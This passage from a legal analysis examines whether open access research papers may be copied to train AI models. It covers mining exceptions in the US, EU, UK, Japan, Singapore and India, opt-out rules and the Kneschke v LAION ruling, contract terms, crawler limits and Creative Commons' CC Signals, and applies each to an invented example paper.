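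Japan's exception is among the broadest. Under Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, anyone may use a work in any way necessary, even commercially, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. The article gives data analysis as an example of such a use, but it doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In guidance from 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of a developer who copies, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis, which harms the market for that database. Publishers who sell mining access to their journals could argue that this example covers them. The agency also considers that the article does not protect a developer who trains a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works.

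Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act allows copying for "computational data analysis", including commercial analysis, and rightholders cannot opt out. The user must have lawful access, may not use the copies for anything else, and may share them only to let others check the results or for joint research. A company could train on an open access paper under this exception but could not publish its training corpus.

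India has no mining exception. Its law allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research", and one question in ANI v OpenAI is whether a company's training could count. The news agency ANI brought the suit in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, and publishers asked to intervene. The court also set out to decide whether storing articles for training infringes copyright, whether the chatbot's answers do, and whether Indian courts have jurisdiction when OpenAI's servers are in the United States. In December 2025, with the suit still undecided, a government committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work without permission, as long as they paid royalties.

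In India, publishers lost a case comparable to Texaco. Oxford, Cambridge and Taylor & Francis sued a copy shop at Delhi University that sold students packs of photocopied book chapters, and in 2016 the Delhi High Court ruled for the shop under an exception for teaching. That exception wouldn't cover a model developer, but the ruling shows how much depends on the wording of each statute.

### What each country's law means for the illustrative paper

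For the company in the example, the exceptions matter only for the two copies of the final article under CC BY-NC-ND, because the preprint's CC BY licence permits commercial copying in every country.

| Country | Exception | Main conditions | Effect on the final article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Fair use | Courts weigh purpose, nature of the work, amount copied and market effect | Probably usable for a general chatbot under the 2025 rulings; riskier for a tool that competes with the publisher |
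| EU, Article 3 | Mining for scientific research | Research organisation or heritage institution; lawful access | Not open to the company; a university could use both copies for research despite the footer |
| EU, Article 4 | Mining for any purpose | Lawful access; no valid reservation | Usable if the exception covers training and no valid reservation applies; the footer may remove the journal's copy |
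| United Kingdom | Computational analysis | Non-commercial research only; lawful access | Company needs permission for both copies |
| Japan | Use without "enjoyment" of the work | No unreasonable harm to the copyright owner | Usable, unless the publisher can show harm to a market such as paid mining access |
| Singapore | Computational data analysis | Lawful access; no other use; very limited sharing | Usable for training, but the company can't publish the corpus under the exception |
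| India | Fair dealing | Private or personal use, including research | Company should assume that it needs permission |

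## Does a licence or a notice count as an opt-out under EU law?

Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a company may copy and mine any paper it can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out. To opt out under Article 4(3), the rightholder must have "expressly reserved" that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. Recital 18, in the directive's preamble, is stricter and accepts only machine-readable reservations for online content, giving "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" as examples. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

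The article gives machine-readable means as an example of how to opt out, while the recital requires them. A recital helps interpret a directive but isn't binding by itself. The recital also counts website terms as machine-readable, although lawyers write them for people to read. Neither passage defines "machine-readable".

Each member state had to write the rule into its own law. Germany adopted the stricter version. Under section 44b(3) of its Copyright Act, a reservation for works available online is effective only if it is machine-readable.

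### Whether choosing NC or ND is a reservation

After a public consultation, Creative Commons (2021) stated that the terms of its licences cannot be read as a reservation under Article 4. It argues that the licences do not apply to uses covered by an exception, so the NC and ND terms cannot affect those uses. It also argues that the licences exist to permit more than copyright does by default. A company may mine an article that is free online with no licence or notice, so it would be odd if adding a public permission took that freedom away.

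The first reason is circular as stated. Section 2(a)(2) sets the licence aside where an exception applies, but Article 4 applies only if nobody has reserved the use, and whether the NC term reserves it is the point in dispute. Section 8(a), which Creative Commons cites only in a footnote, avoids this problem. It bars any reading of the licence that would restrict a use someone could lawfully make without the licence's permission. If the same paper had no licence, a company could mine it under Article 4, so section 8(a) rules out reading the NC term as a reservation.

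Luth writes as if the opposite were true. Since most open works are free online, he says, people who mine them for anything other than research may do so only "to the extent stated in the open access licences". He does not argue the point, and it conflicts with his own list of routes for developers, in which Article 4 is separate from complying with the licence. A publisher could still argue that an author who picks CC BY-NC-ND has publicly declined to permit commercial use. A crawler can detect that choice, because Creative Commons supplies machine-readable code that states a licence's limits, so an NC licence is closer in form to a valid opt-out than most website footers are.

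The argument that a licence counts as an opt-out is weaker on the word "expressly". Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to have expressly reserved the use of the work for mining, and none of the six Creative Commons licences mentions mining. Section 2(b)(3) of the NC licences does contain the words "expressly reserves", but it reserves the right to collect royalties. CC BY 4.0 has nearly the same clause, so anyone who treats it as a mining reservation would have to accept that CC BY papers are reserved too. Version 3.0 offers slightly more support, since it reserves all rights that the licence does not expressly grant. But it also preserves uses that copyright exceptions allow, so Creative Commons' answer applies here too.

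Creative Commons has the better argument about its own licences, but that argument does not extend to publishers' own licences. Elsevier's user licence, for example, explicitly allows mining only for non-commercial purposes. That is much closer to an express reservation, though it would still have to meet the requirement on form.

Creative Commons also accepts the central step in the publishers' argument, that a reservation made outside the licence removes the Article 4 exception and leaves the licence to govern the copying. In its view the reservation does nothing more, so a notice forbidding non-commercial mining of a CC BY-NC paper would contradict the licence and have no effect.

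### Kneschke v LAION

The main case on the form of a reservation is about a photograph. The German non-profit LAION built its dataset from an American one that paired web links to images with descriptions. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and discarded the poor matches. The resulting free dataset contains 5.85 billion image links with their descriptions, but not the images.

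One download was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock photo agency's website. The agency prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that this prohibition appeared in ordinary language in both the terms of service and the site's source code. Kneschke sued for an injunction.

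The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION had copied the picture for scientific research. Although that settled the case, the judges also doubted that LAION could use Article 4, seemingly because of the opt-out, but left the point undecided, according to Bristows' *First court decision on text and data mining copyright exceptions*. They suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable because AI systems can now interpret such text. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) points out that the court did not consider what software could do in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture.

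On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the dismissal, this time under both exceptions. The judges relied on a passage in the German legislature's explanatory notes, which requires that the automated processes typical of mining "can actually be carried out automatically" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The opt-out failed because Kneschke had not shown that the agency's sentence met this standard in the second half of 2021. The rightholder therefore has to prove that a notice was machine-readable at the time of the copying.

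The court also did not decide whether training a generative model is mining. It reasoned that comparing a picture with its caption produces information, so LAION's checking was mining regardless of what others later did with the dataset. By the same reasoning, software that sorts a corpus of papers by language or quality is probably mining too.

Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the ruling the first substantive engagement by a court with machine-readable reservations in an AI context. A later case could still come out differently. A publisher suing over a 2026 crawl could bring evidence that a crawler paired with a language model can find and understand a notice in a footer. That would make it much harder to dismiss the claim by Haralambos Marmanis of the Copyright Clearance Center that plain English is machine-readable.

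Reading a notice is easier than acting on it correctly. If a page's footer reserves all rights but the article above it is marked CC BY, software has to work out which statement governs the article, and even lawyers disagree about such pages. A number in a file, such as the 1 or 0 used by the TDM Reservation Protocol, needs no interpretation, although publishers sometimes set the wrong one.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which set the hearing for 3 September 2026 (press release translated in CEPIC, *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case*, 2026). Shortly afterwards, the court was "poised" to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and ask about machine-readable opt-outs, among other things, according to Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026). The judges will announce their decision on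 17 December 2026 (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026).

Referring the LAION questions to the Court of Justice would delay an answer by years. The Court received the Hungarian court's questions in Like Company v Google in April 2025. Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion 19 months later, and the Court has yet to give judgment. At that pace, it would not rule on the LAION questions before the second half of 2028.

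The *Like Company* case is unlikely to settle the matter sooner. The four questions, as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises them, concern training and the chatbot's answers, and the table of contents in Szpunar's opinion has no heading on the form of a reservation. Gauci (2025), in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, had expected the Court to use the case to define an appropriate reservation.

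### DPG Media v HowardsHome

A Dutch court addressed the question earlier, in a case about HowardsHome, a commercial service that alerts its customers to Dutch news. TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright* reports that the service processed up to 30,000 links a day from RSS feeds, the lists of new articles that websites publish for software to read. For each article, it showed the title, the source, at most 150 characters of text and sometimes a small picture. The publishers that sued included DPG Media and Mediahuis, which together hold more than 90% of the Dutch market for commercial online news.

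The publishers said they had reserved the right to text and data mining. HowardsHome replied that their robots.txt files excluded only certain AI bots and so were not an opt-out from its service. On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court dismissed all the claims. According to CMS's *DPG Media B.V., Mediahuis Nederland B.V., Mediahuis NRC B.V. v Knowledge Exchange*, it did so because the short extracts fell within the exception for quotation and press reviews, and because the publishers had not backed up their assertion that they had expressly reserved that right.

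Gauci, who worked from an unofficial translation, says the judges treated recital 18 as binding, so that only metadata, tags or other technical means can reserve rights in public online content. CMS's summary supports a narrower reading, that the problem was a failure of evidence. Both readings are unfavourable to a publisher that relies on a sentence in its footer.

A journal that uses robots.txt to block the crawlers of five AI companies by name has arguably reserved no rights against a sixth. It is safer to block every crawler except those of the search engines the journal wants, or to use a signal that is specifically about mining.

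Gauci contrasts the Amsterdam and Hamburg court rulings, but he checked his sources in October 2025, before the Hamburg appeal ruling. Since then, the Dutch and German courts have taken similar positions. He proposes a compromise in which content on the open web would need a machine-readable reservation, while a statement in words would be enough for content behind access controls. Open access papers would therefore always need a machine-readable reservation.

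He worries that that half favours large publishers with technical staff. The problem seems manageable for a small journal, since a robots.txt file is a few lines long. Individual authors are worse off, because an author who posts a preprint on arXiv cannot edit arXiv's robots.txt file or the information its server sends to crawlers. The PDF's metadata is about the only place left for an opt-out, and a developer who works from the LaTeX source will not see it.

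### Who may reserve the rights

Article 4(3) lets "rightholders" opt out but does not say what happens when the author holds the copyright and a publisher holds an exclusive licence. The LAION case offers a little guidance, because Kneschke relied on a notice that his agency had posted. According to the press release on the appeal ruling, the notice failed because of its form, and the release reports no objection to the agency having posted it.

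The German music collecting society GEMA offers a better model. At its members' meeting in May 2022, it changed its standard contract so that songwriters and music publishers would grant it the power to declare mining reservations, according to the Munich judgment in its case against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). It evidently preferred an explicit grant to arguing that managing the rights already gave it that power. Its 2023 rates for online music also require the websites it licenses to declare a reservation themselves.

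A scholarly publisher could copy the first step by adding a sentence to its author agreement. Without that sentence, its position depends on whether its exclusive licence covers commercial reuse, as Elsevier's does for CC BY-NC articles.

If only the author holds rights in a text, nobody else can reserve them. Luth makes this point about Wikipedia, whose editors keep the copyright in their text, so the foundation that runs the site has no rights to reserve. A journal that leaves all rights with its authors is in the same position, even if its footer includes a reservation. The directive does not specify whether one co-author can reserve rights for the others, so the answer depends on national rules on joint works.

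### Copies on other sites

Article 4(3) can be read in two ways on whether a publisher's reservation covers a copy in PubMed Central that has no notice. On one reading it does, because rightholders reserve the use of "works", and a work is the same work wherever a copy is stored. But the reservation must also be "appropriate", and the Hamburg appeal court's standard is hard to meet with a signal that the miner's software never encounters.

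LAION fetched each picture directly from a web address listed in someone else's dataset, so its software did not need to open the agency's terms. Bulk downloads of papers work similarly. The appeal court rejected the notice for other reasons, so it did not have to decide whether a notice on one page protects a file fetched from a different address.

The second view seems more likely to prevail, at least against a company that didn't know of the reservation. Under the directive, signals should be machine-readable so that software can respect them, and requiring miners to search the web for notices elsewhere would defeat that purpose. A company that had already crawled the journal's site and recorded the reservation, then took the same article from PubMed Central, would have a weaker case.

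Publishers can improve their position by putting the reservation inside the article. Anyone who shares a paper under a Creative Commons 4.0 licence must keep the copyright notice that came with it. If that notice in the PDF includes the reservation, people who repost the paper under the licence arguably have to keep the reservation too. This does not apply to a website footer, which does not come with the paper.

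### Reservations added later

A publisher can reserve mining a year after publishing a paper under a Creative Commons licence, even though the licence is irrevocable. The reservation withdraws the paper from a legal exception that exists independently of the licence, and leaves the licence's permissions intact. As with a reservation made at publication, this mainly affects papers with an NC term.

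The date of a notice matters because the Hamburg court judged the notice as it stood when LAION copied the picture. If other courts do the same, a footer added in 2025 has no effect on a download made in 2023. The Swiss Apertus project went well beyond this by applying the crawler blocks in place in January 2025 to pages collected as early as 2013.

However, Article 4 lets a company keep copies made before a reservation only for as long as the mining requires. Each new training run also makes further copies, if only briefly, so a rightholder could argue that a run begun after the reservation needs permission even if the corpus is older. None of these rulings deals with that situation.

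### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separately requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under Article 53(1)(c), this policy must in particular provide for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Act does not define a valid reservation, and it does not make an NC term one, so a provider's policy has to deal with NC papers only where no exception covers the copying.

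The duty makes the provider look for reservations, whereas Article 4 alone only removes a defence once a rightholder sues. According to recital 106 of the Act, the duty also applies wherever the training took place, so a US company relying on fair use would still need such a policy to sell its model in Europe. It is disputed whether a recital can extend EU copyright rules that far.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the duty and was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026. In its July 2026 reply to a critical resolution on generative AI and copyright, the Commission stressed that supervision covers every provider, whether or not it has signed the code of practice (*Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, 2026).

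That code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance. Signatories commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, shows to be workable. They also commit to honouring other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards organisation has adopted or an EU-level process has approved. Under the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), that process should look for protocols that are state of the art, widely adopted by rightholders in different cultural sectors, and generally agreed.

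The second commitment is the important one for publishers because robots.txt cannot distinguish mining from other reasons for collecting a page. The TDM Reservation Protocol is not an official standard, so signatories probably don't have to follow it until the EU-level process approves it.

The Commission has been slow to approve opt-out formats. It consulted on a list of accepted formats and extended the deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. It plans to review the list at least every two years after publishing it, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. In its July reply, the Commission said it was still working with interested groups to identify formats they could generally agree on.

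The same reply describes a study, then nearly finished, of a central registry of reservations. Software would compute a digital fingerprint from a work's content and look it up in the registry. A rightholder could then reserve rights in a paper once, and a developer could recognise the paper in PubMed Central, a scraped web page or another company's corpus. Of the measures under discussion, this would best solve the problem of copies without notices. It would need careful design for scholarly papers, because a preprint under CC BY and the final article under CC BY-NC-ND can have almost identical text but need different results from the lookup.

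The March draft of the code preserves the rightholder's freedom to reserve rights "in any appropriate manner", but its commitments concern machine-readable protocols. It therefore does not fully support Gauci's reading that providers must detect reservations in plain language as well as in machine-readable form. A signatory can comply with the code and still infringe copyright if its crawler ignored a footer that a court later accepts as a valid reservation. The European Commission leaves the meaning of Article 4(3) to the Court of Justice.

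### The illustrative paper

For the company in the invented example, the licence on the final article reserves nothing, so its position in the EU depends on the publisher's footer. The footer is express because it names text and data mining and AI training, but its form is the weak point. If the company crawled the journal's site in early 2024, the publisher would have to prove that software of that time could act on a sentence in a footer, and under the Hamburg appeal ruling it might well fail. The publisher would have better evidence for a crawl in late 2026. If it had also set a TDM Reservation Protocol value or blocked the company's crawler in robots.txt, it would have a strong case for either date, and the company could not rely on CC BY-NC-ND for permission instead.

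The publisher must still show that its exclusive licence "to publish" lets it reserve mining rights, so the company would ask to see the contract. A clause like GEMA's would settle the point. Without one, the company could argue that only the four authors could have opted out, and they did not do so.

The PubMed Central copy has no footer, so the company can probably rely on Article 4 to mine it unless the company already knew of the reservation. The preprint is the safest of the three to mine because its CC BY licence would still allow copying for commercial training even if the authors later reserved mining on arXiv.

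Almost none of this affects a university. If it trains a model for scientific research, Article 3 lets it copy both versions of the final article, and no reservation can stop it, as the Hamburg appeal court confirmed for the German version of the rule. If it trains a model for another non-commercial purpose, such as answering students' questions about enrolment, it has to rely on Article 4. The footer might remove that exception, but CC BY-NC-ND would then permit the copying.

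The university could also do what LAION did and publish a dataset of links to papers without the papers themselves. The Hamburg appeal court treated LAION as a research organisation even though commercial developers could use its dataset. A company that downloaded papers from the links would be making its own copies and would need its own exception or licence for each one.

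## Can site terms and access contracts add the missing restriction?

A publisher whose website footer fails as a reservation under Article 4 can still argue that the company training the model agreed to the footer's terms. Copyright binds everyone, but it covers only certain acts and has exceptions. People can promise nearly anything in a contract, including not to train a model on text that the law lets them copy, though the contract binds only those who accept it. The terms of the site or service that supplies a paper might therefore contain a restriction that the paper's licence lacks.

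This argument can fail if the paper's licence forbids the host to add terms, if national law voids those terms, or if the company never agreed to them when it crawled the site.

### Licensors, licensees and added terms

Section 2(a)(5) of the Creative Commons licences stops licensees, but not the rightholder who granted the licence, from adding terms that restrict the next recipient. Section 6(c) allows the rightholder to offer the same work under separate terms as well. Creative Commons' drafting notes, *4.0/Technical protection measures*, likewise describe the matching ban on technical locks as a limit on licensees.

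Whether a publisher may add a ban on training therefore depends on how it got the article. If it took over the copyright and then applied the licence itself, it is the licensor, and the licence's clause against added restrictions does not bind it. If the authors kept their copyright and gave the publisher an exclusive licence, the publisher's right to post the article comes from that agreement, so the clause probably doesn't bind it either. A repository that finds a CC BY paper online and reposts it with no other permission is the clearest case of a licensee. If it forbids training, it breaks the licence and loses its right to distribute the paper unless it fixes the problem in time. Its readers keep their rights under CC BY, because every recipient gets the licence directly from the licensor.

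Even a licensee can add some terms, because the clause protects only the rights that the licence grants. CC BY-NC grants no right to copy for commercial purposes, so a repository that bans commercial training on a CC BY-NC paper restricts no right granted by the licence, though it may be trying to restrict copying that a copyright exception allows. The same ban on a CC BY paper would breach the clause.

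Creative Commons recognises in *Modifying the CC licenses* that it cannot prohibit separate agreements. But its trademark rule against presenting a restricted work as Creative Commons-licensed also covers restrictions in a site's terms of use or download terms. Examples include bans on sharing in certain formats, definitions of "non-commercial" based on the type of user instead of the purpose, and demands for more elaborate credit than the licence requires. A publisher may charge for access to a CC BY article, but it may not then stop the buyer from reposting it.

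Under this rule, a journal should not show a CC BY button above a footer that reserves AI training rights. Elsevier's demand for credit from anyone who mines a CC BY article would also break the rule if Elsevier means it as a duty beyond the licence. Creative Commons' *Making TOS Work With CC* tells site owners to remove such provisions from their terms of service. The rule doesn't cancel the added term, so a developer's better argument in court is that a page showing both an open licence and a ban is ambiguous, and that the developer relied on the licence.

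### Contract override in Europe and Singapore

Some legislatures have made certain copyright exceptions override contracts. In the EU, Article 7 of the 2019 directive makes any contract term contrary to the Article 3 research exception unenforceable, but it doesn't protect Article 4, the exception that companies use, in the same way. A university that accepts a publisher's ban on mining can therefore ignore it when mining for scientific research, while a company that accepts the same ban is bound by it.

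The omission makes sense, since a rightholder can already remove a work from Article 4. But it means that one sentence in a contract can be both a reservation, which exposes the company to a copyright claim, and a promise. If a court finds that the sentence was not a valid reservation because it was not machine-readable, the promise may still bind the company, provided the company agreed to it. The publisher would then have only a contract claim and would face the usual difficulty of proving a financial loss.

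The EU's Court of Justice has already let contracts fill this kind of gap. In Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015), a price comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned commercial scraping. The Court held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not limit what its owner can forbid by contract.

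Communia (2019) points out that the directive protects both mining exceptions against technical locks but does not let users break a lock themselves, so a lock can still prevent lawful mining in practice.

In the United Kingdom, section 29A(5) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* makes a contract term unenforceable so far as it restricts copying that the mining exception allows. That exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a model to sell already needs copyright permission. A contract would only give the publisher an additional claim for breach of contract.

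Singapore protects companies too. Section 187 of its Copyright Act voids any term that "directly or indirectly" excludes or restricts computational data analysis, and LawPlayer's *Copyright Act 2021 s 187* shows that this applies to contracts made before the section took effect. SIIA (2024), a trade body for software and information companies, told the government that limiting people's freedom to license content for data analysis was ill-advised.

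The Singapore exception still requires lawful access, so contract terms can affect whether it applies. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) distinguishes terms on accessing a work from terms on using it afterwards. Its examples of access terms are bans on entering non-public areas of a service, using routes other than the provider's own, and overloading the service. A ban on training is void, but a company that breaks an access term may lose the exception altogether and so infringe copyright by copying.

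Whether it loses the exception is uncertain. Under an illustration in the Act, breaching a database's terms of use counts as unlawful access, but the Academy doubts the illustration can have that effect, because breaking a contract is not in itself against the law. It recommends an amendment to settle the matter. The government consulted the public on the question between August and October 2026 in MinLaw's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026).

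The same consultation covers contracts that permit only personal or non-commercial use and don't mention data analysis. Such a term is void if it indirectly restricts the exception, which would affect journal websites that use this wording. The NC term in a Creative Commons licence avoids the problem because the licence doesn't restrict uses that an exception allows.

### Preemption in the United States

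American law has no equivalent of these provisions. The dispute there is about preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright.

In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that limited buyers of a telephone directory on CD-ROM to non-commercial use. Copyright did not stop anyone from copying the listings, but the court reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone.

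The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in ML Genius v. Google, an unpublished 2022 order. Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it mostly does not own, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. The court dismissed the claim because the promise Genius was trying to enforce was too close to copyright. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), Judge Alsup, who later decided Bartz v. Anthropic, rejected X's claims about the scraping and sale of public posts. X did not own the posts, and he thought it was trying to build a private copyright system.

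A publisher whose open access authors keep their copyright looks more like Genius or X than like ProCD, which had compiled its own directory. A publisher with exclusive commercial rights can sue for infringement rather than for breach of contract, but the defendant can then raise fair use, the defence the contract was meant to avoid.

| Place | Who can ignore a contract ban on mining | Position of a company training a commercial model |
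| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Research and heritage institutions relying on Article 3 | Bound if it accepted the ban |
| United Kingdom | Non-commercial researchers | Bound if it accepted the ban; needs copyright permission anyway |
| Singapore | Anyone relying on the data analysis exception | Not bound by the ban, but terms about access may still matter |
| United States | No statutory rule | Depends on the court |

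### Whether a crawler accepts anything

Most of the argument about override matters only if the company made a contract. Ang, in *The Web Scrapers World of Copyright Exceptions and Contractual Overrides*, says website terms "might" bind people who use scrapers, and the caution is sensible. Many sites state on a linked page that anyone who uses the site accepts its terms. Lawyers call this browsewrap, as opposed to clickwrap, where the user has to click a button to agree.

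US courts are reluctant to enforce browsewrap against someone who didn't know about it. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a visible link to the terms at the bottom of each page was not enough to bind a user. A user who knows about the terms can be bound by them. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each reply came with terms that restricted marketing. Verio admitted that it knew about the terms, and the Second Circuit held that it accepted them by continuing to take the data.

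An open access publisher could rely on the second case by sending an AI company its terms and asking it to stop crawling. If the company keeps crawling, a court may find that it accepted the terms. If a crawler visits thousands of journals and its operator has never read their terms, Nguyen seems the closer precedent. The publisher also can't point to an account or a login, because open access papers don't need one. The lack of a login mattered in Meta v. Bright Data (2024), where a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not cover logged-out scraping of public pages.

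The Academy observes that crawlers can read and obey robots.txt but can't interpret contract terms. However, it thinks a robots.txt file is unlikely to be an enforceable contract, because compliance is voluntary. It was reluctant to recommend giving robots.txt legal force in Singapore, because the same ban would be void there if written as a contract term.

Agreements for an API (a service that lets software request data directly) don't raise this doubt. To get a key for Elsevier's API, a researcher has to accept a click-through agreement, which Elsevier summarises in its *Text and Data Mining (TDM) License*. The key is personal and gives access to articles the researcher's institution subscribes to, for non-commercial mining only. Users may not quote more than 200 characters from an article or systematically keep the dataset, which rules out building a pretraining corpus from it.

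Elsevier lets the author's licence govern the mining of open access articles, so the agreement does not add a ban on training to a CC BY paper. But it forbids users to run robots on any Elsevier website, so a researcher who has accepted it could breach it by scraping a CC BY article from the journal's website, even though mining the same article through the API would be allowed. The agreement does not bind a company that never asked for a key, or anyone who later receives the text from a key holder, though the key holder may have broken the agreement by passing it on.

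### Limits on crawling itself

Hosts can also restrict how fast and by what route anyone downloads papers, whatever the papers' licences. PubMed Central allows bulk retrieval only through its four named services. arXiv directs large-scale users to its own bulk routes, including an Amazon storage service where the downloader pays for the transfer. arXiv also limits its API to one request every three seconds.

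The reasons are mostly about money and server capacity. According to Smithers, arXiv says its server capacity is limited and that indiscriminate downloading burdens it financially and interferes with human readers. Crossref, the DOI registry, receives around a billion metadata requests a month. It revised its rate limits after request volumes tripled over five years and the service became unstable at times. AI crawlers may account for only part of that rise. The 2025 disruptions to open access book services are more direct evidence of the strain from AI scraping, because the services themselves named it as the cause.

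Limits of this kind avoid most legal objections to site terms. A reader who has to download a CC BY paper slowly can still do everything the licence allows with it, so the limit doesn't obviously restrict the licensed rights. Article 3 of the EU directive expressly lets rightholders protect the security and integrity of their networks, even against university researchers, as long as the measures go no further than necessary. In the United States, a promise not to overload a server is less like a copyright restriction than a promise not to copy is. The host can also enforce a limit without going to court, by blocking the crawler.

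Such limits don't prevent training, because bulk services provide whole collections and a company that uses them properly gets the papers.

Some hosts go further and block AI crawlers entirely. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) lists bot blocking, rate limits and paid APIs among the forms of "defensive enclosure" it sees spreading. It also includes publishers, such as the computing society ACM, that recommend CC BY-NC-ND as a means of control. Creative Commons objects that these measures treat all machine use alike. A block aimed at an AI company can also stop a web archive or a researcher.

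### From CC Signals to a contract for bulk access

Creative Commons has tried to create an option between open and closed access. When it announced CC Signals in June 2025, it described the signals as "legally binding in some cases and normative in others", according to The Living Library's *Introducing CC Signals*. A rightholder would attach a signal to a collection to ask for something in return for AI use. It could ask for credit, or for a contribution in money or in kind to the creators or their wider community. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a rightholder could also ask that only open-source AI models use the material, with a choice of stricter and looser definitions of open source.

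Technically, a CC signal was an exception to an opt-out. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Le Meur reproduced an example in which a web server's reply to a crawler refuses generative AI training, except by developers who give credit and contribute to the wider community. Someone who only wanted to refuse would not need a CC signal.

The first public test version was due in November 2025, but the project changed direction before one appeared. In December 2025, Creative Commons was planning a pilot on Mozilla Data Collective, a dataset-sharing platform, to test whether the signals could have some legal force. In May 2026, having abandoned its preferences-only approach, it set out plans for enforceable conditions on access to collections. Public-interest uses would be exempt, while heavy bulk users might face more conditions.

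The result is the standard contract for bulk access mentioned earlier, which organisations could use when they offer a collection through an API or dataset download. *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) reports that, before the public test in early 2027, Creative Commons refined the contract at a meeting in Chicago on 2 and 3 November with possible early adopters, including the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and MIT Open Learning. Creative Commons says large-scale automated access, mostly by commercial AI developers, puts unsustainable demands on the organisations that maintain open collections, and that developers should give something back.

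Rick Anderson, the most detailed critic, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen after the May announcement that authors who chose CC BY had already used their control over the work by giving it up. Nobody can narrow the licence's permissions afterwards, and signals about such works are only requests. He also asked who would define "public interest" and "responsible" use, since CC BY requires neither.

A contract answers part of this criticism. It governs the delivery of a large collection, which no Creative Commons licence obliges anyone to provide, and leaves the papers' licences unchanged. A developer who dislikes the terms can still collect the same papers one by one under those licences. This also limits what the contract can restrict, because copies of a CC BY paper usually exist elsewhere. Who decides what is responsible remains an open question.

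The contract also has to comply with Creative Commons' rules. The Wikimedia Foundation does not own the text of Wikipedia and distributes it under CC BY-SA, so it is a licensee bound by the licence's clause on downstream restrictions. It could charge for a fast download or require recipients to report how they use the service. A clause forbidding training on the articles would be much harder to reconcile with the licence and with Creative Commons' trademark rule, which specifically mentions download terms. A publisher that owns or controls the rights in its articles has more freedom under the licence, but the trademark rule still applies to it.

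Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched by web companies in September 2025, sets terms for a website rather than a collection. A site publishes machine-readable terms that crawlers can find through robots.txt, and these can require payment for crawling. An early draft also included a licence that asks only for attribution, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*. Creative Commons worked with the RSL Collective, the group behind the standard, to add a way for developers to contribute to the commons as a whole, not only pay individual sites.

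RSL improves a site's case that a developer knew its terms, because crawler software can read them and the developer can choose how to respond. It might also serve as a machine-readable reservation in the EU. But it doesn't change a paper's licence. A site that uses RSL to demand payment for training on its CC BY articles can charge for its own service, but it can't make a developer who already has the articles pay again.

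### The illustrative paper

In the invented example, the company's crawler collects the final article from the journal's website without clicking to accept any terms. The publisher reserves all mining rights in the site's footer, including rights to the non-commercial mining that CC BY-NC-ND permits, so under Creative Commons' trademark rule it should not be using the CC BY-NC-ND button. The licence's clause on added terms probably doesn't prevent the publisher from adding this restriction, because the publisher's right to publish comes from the four authors, not from the public licence.

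To enforce the footer as a contract, the publisher has to show that the company knew about it, for example from negotiations over a mining licence. If the company knew and kept crawling, a US court might find a contract and would then have to decide whether copyright law displaces it. In the EU, the terms could bind a company that accepted them, even if the footer fails as a reservation. In Singapore, the ban would be void.

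The copy in PubMed Central does not include the footer, and a company that never visited the journal's site has not accepted the journal's terms. The company must still use PubMed Central's bulk services. If it scrapes the main site instead, the archive can block it. Under Singapore's law, the company might also lose the data analysis exception for those copies if the terms it broke formed a contract.

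The company has to respect arXiv's limits on downloading when it gets the arXiv preprint, but CC BY then lets it train on the text. If arXiv relied on that CC BY licence for its own right to distribute the preprint, it could not add a ban on training. If a site that hosts papers in bulk adopts the CC Signals contract in 2027, the company will have to accept the contract to use that site's bulk download. The contract will not cover copies already in the company's corpus or copies it can take from a public corpus such as the Common Pile.

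## What developers disclose about the papers they used

A limit on mining matters in practice only if someone can find out that a developer copied the paper for training. In *Like Company*, Szpunar found no evidence of such copying.

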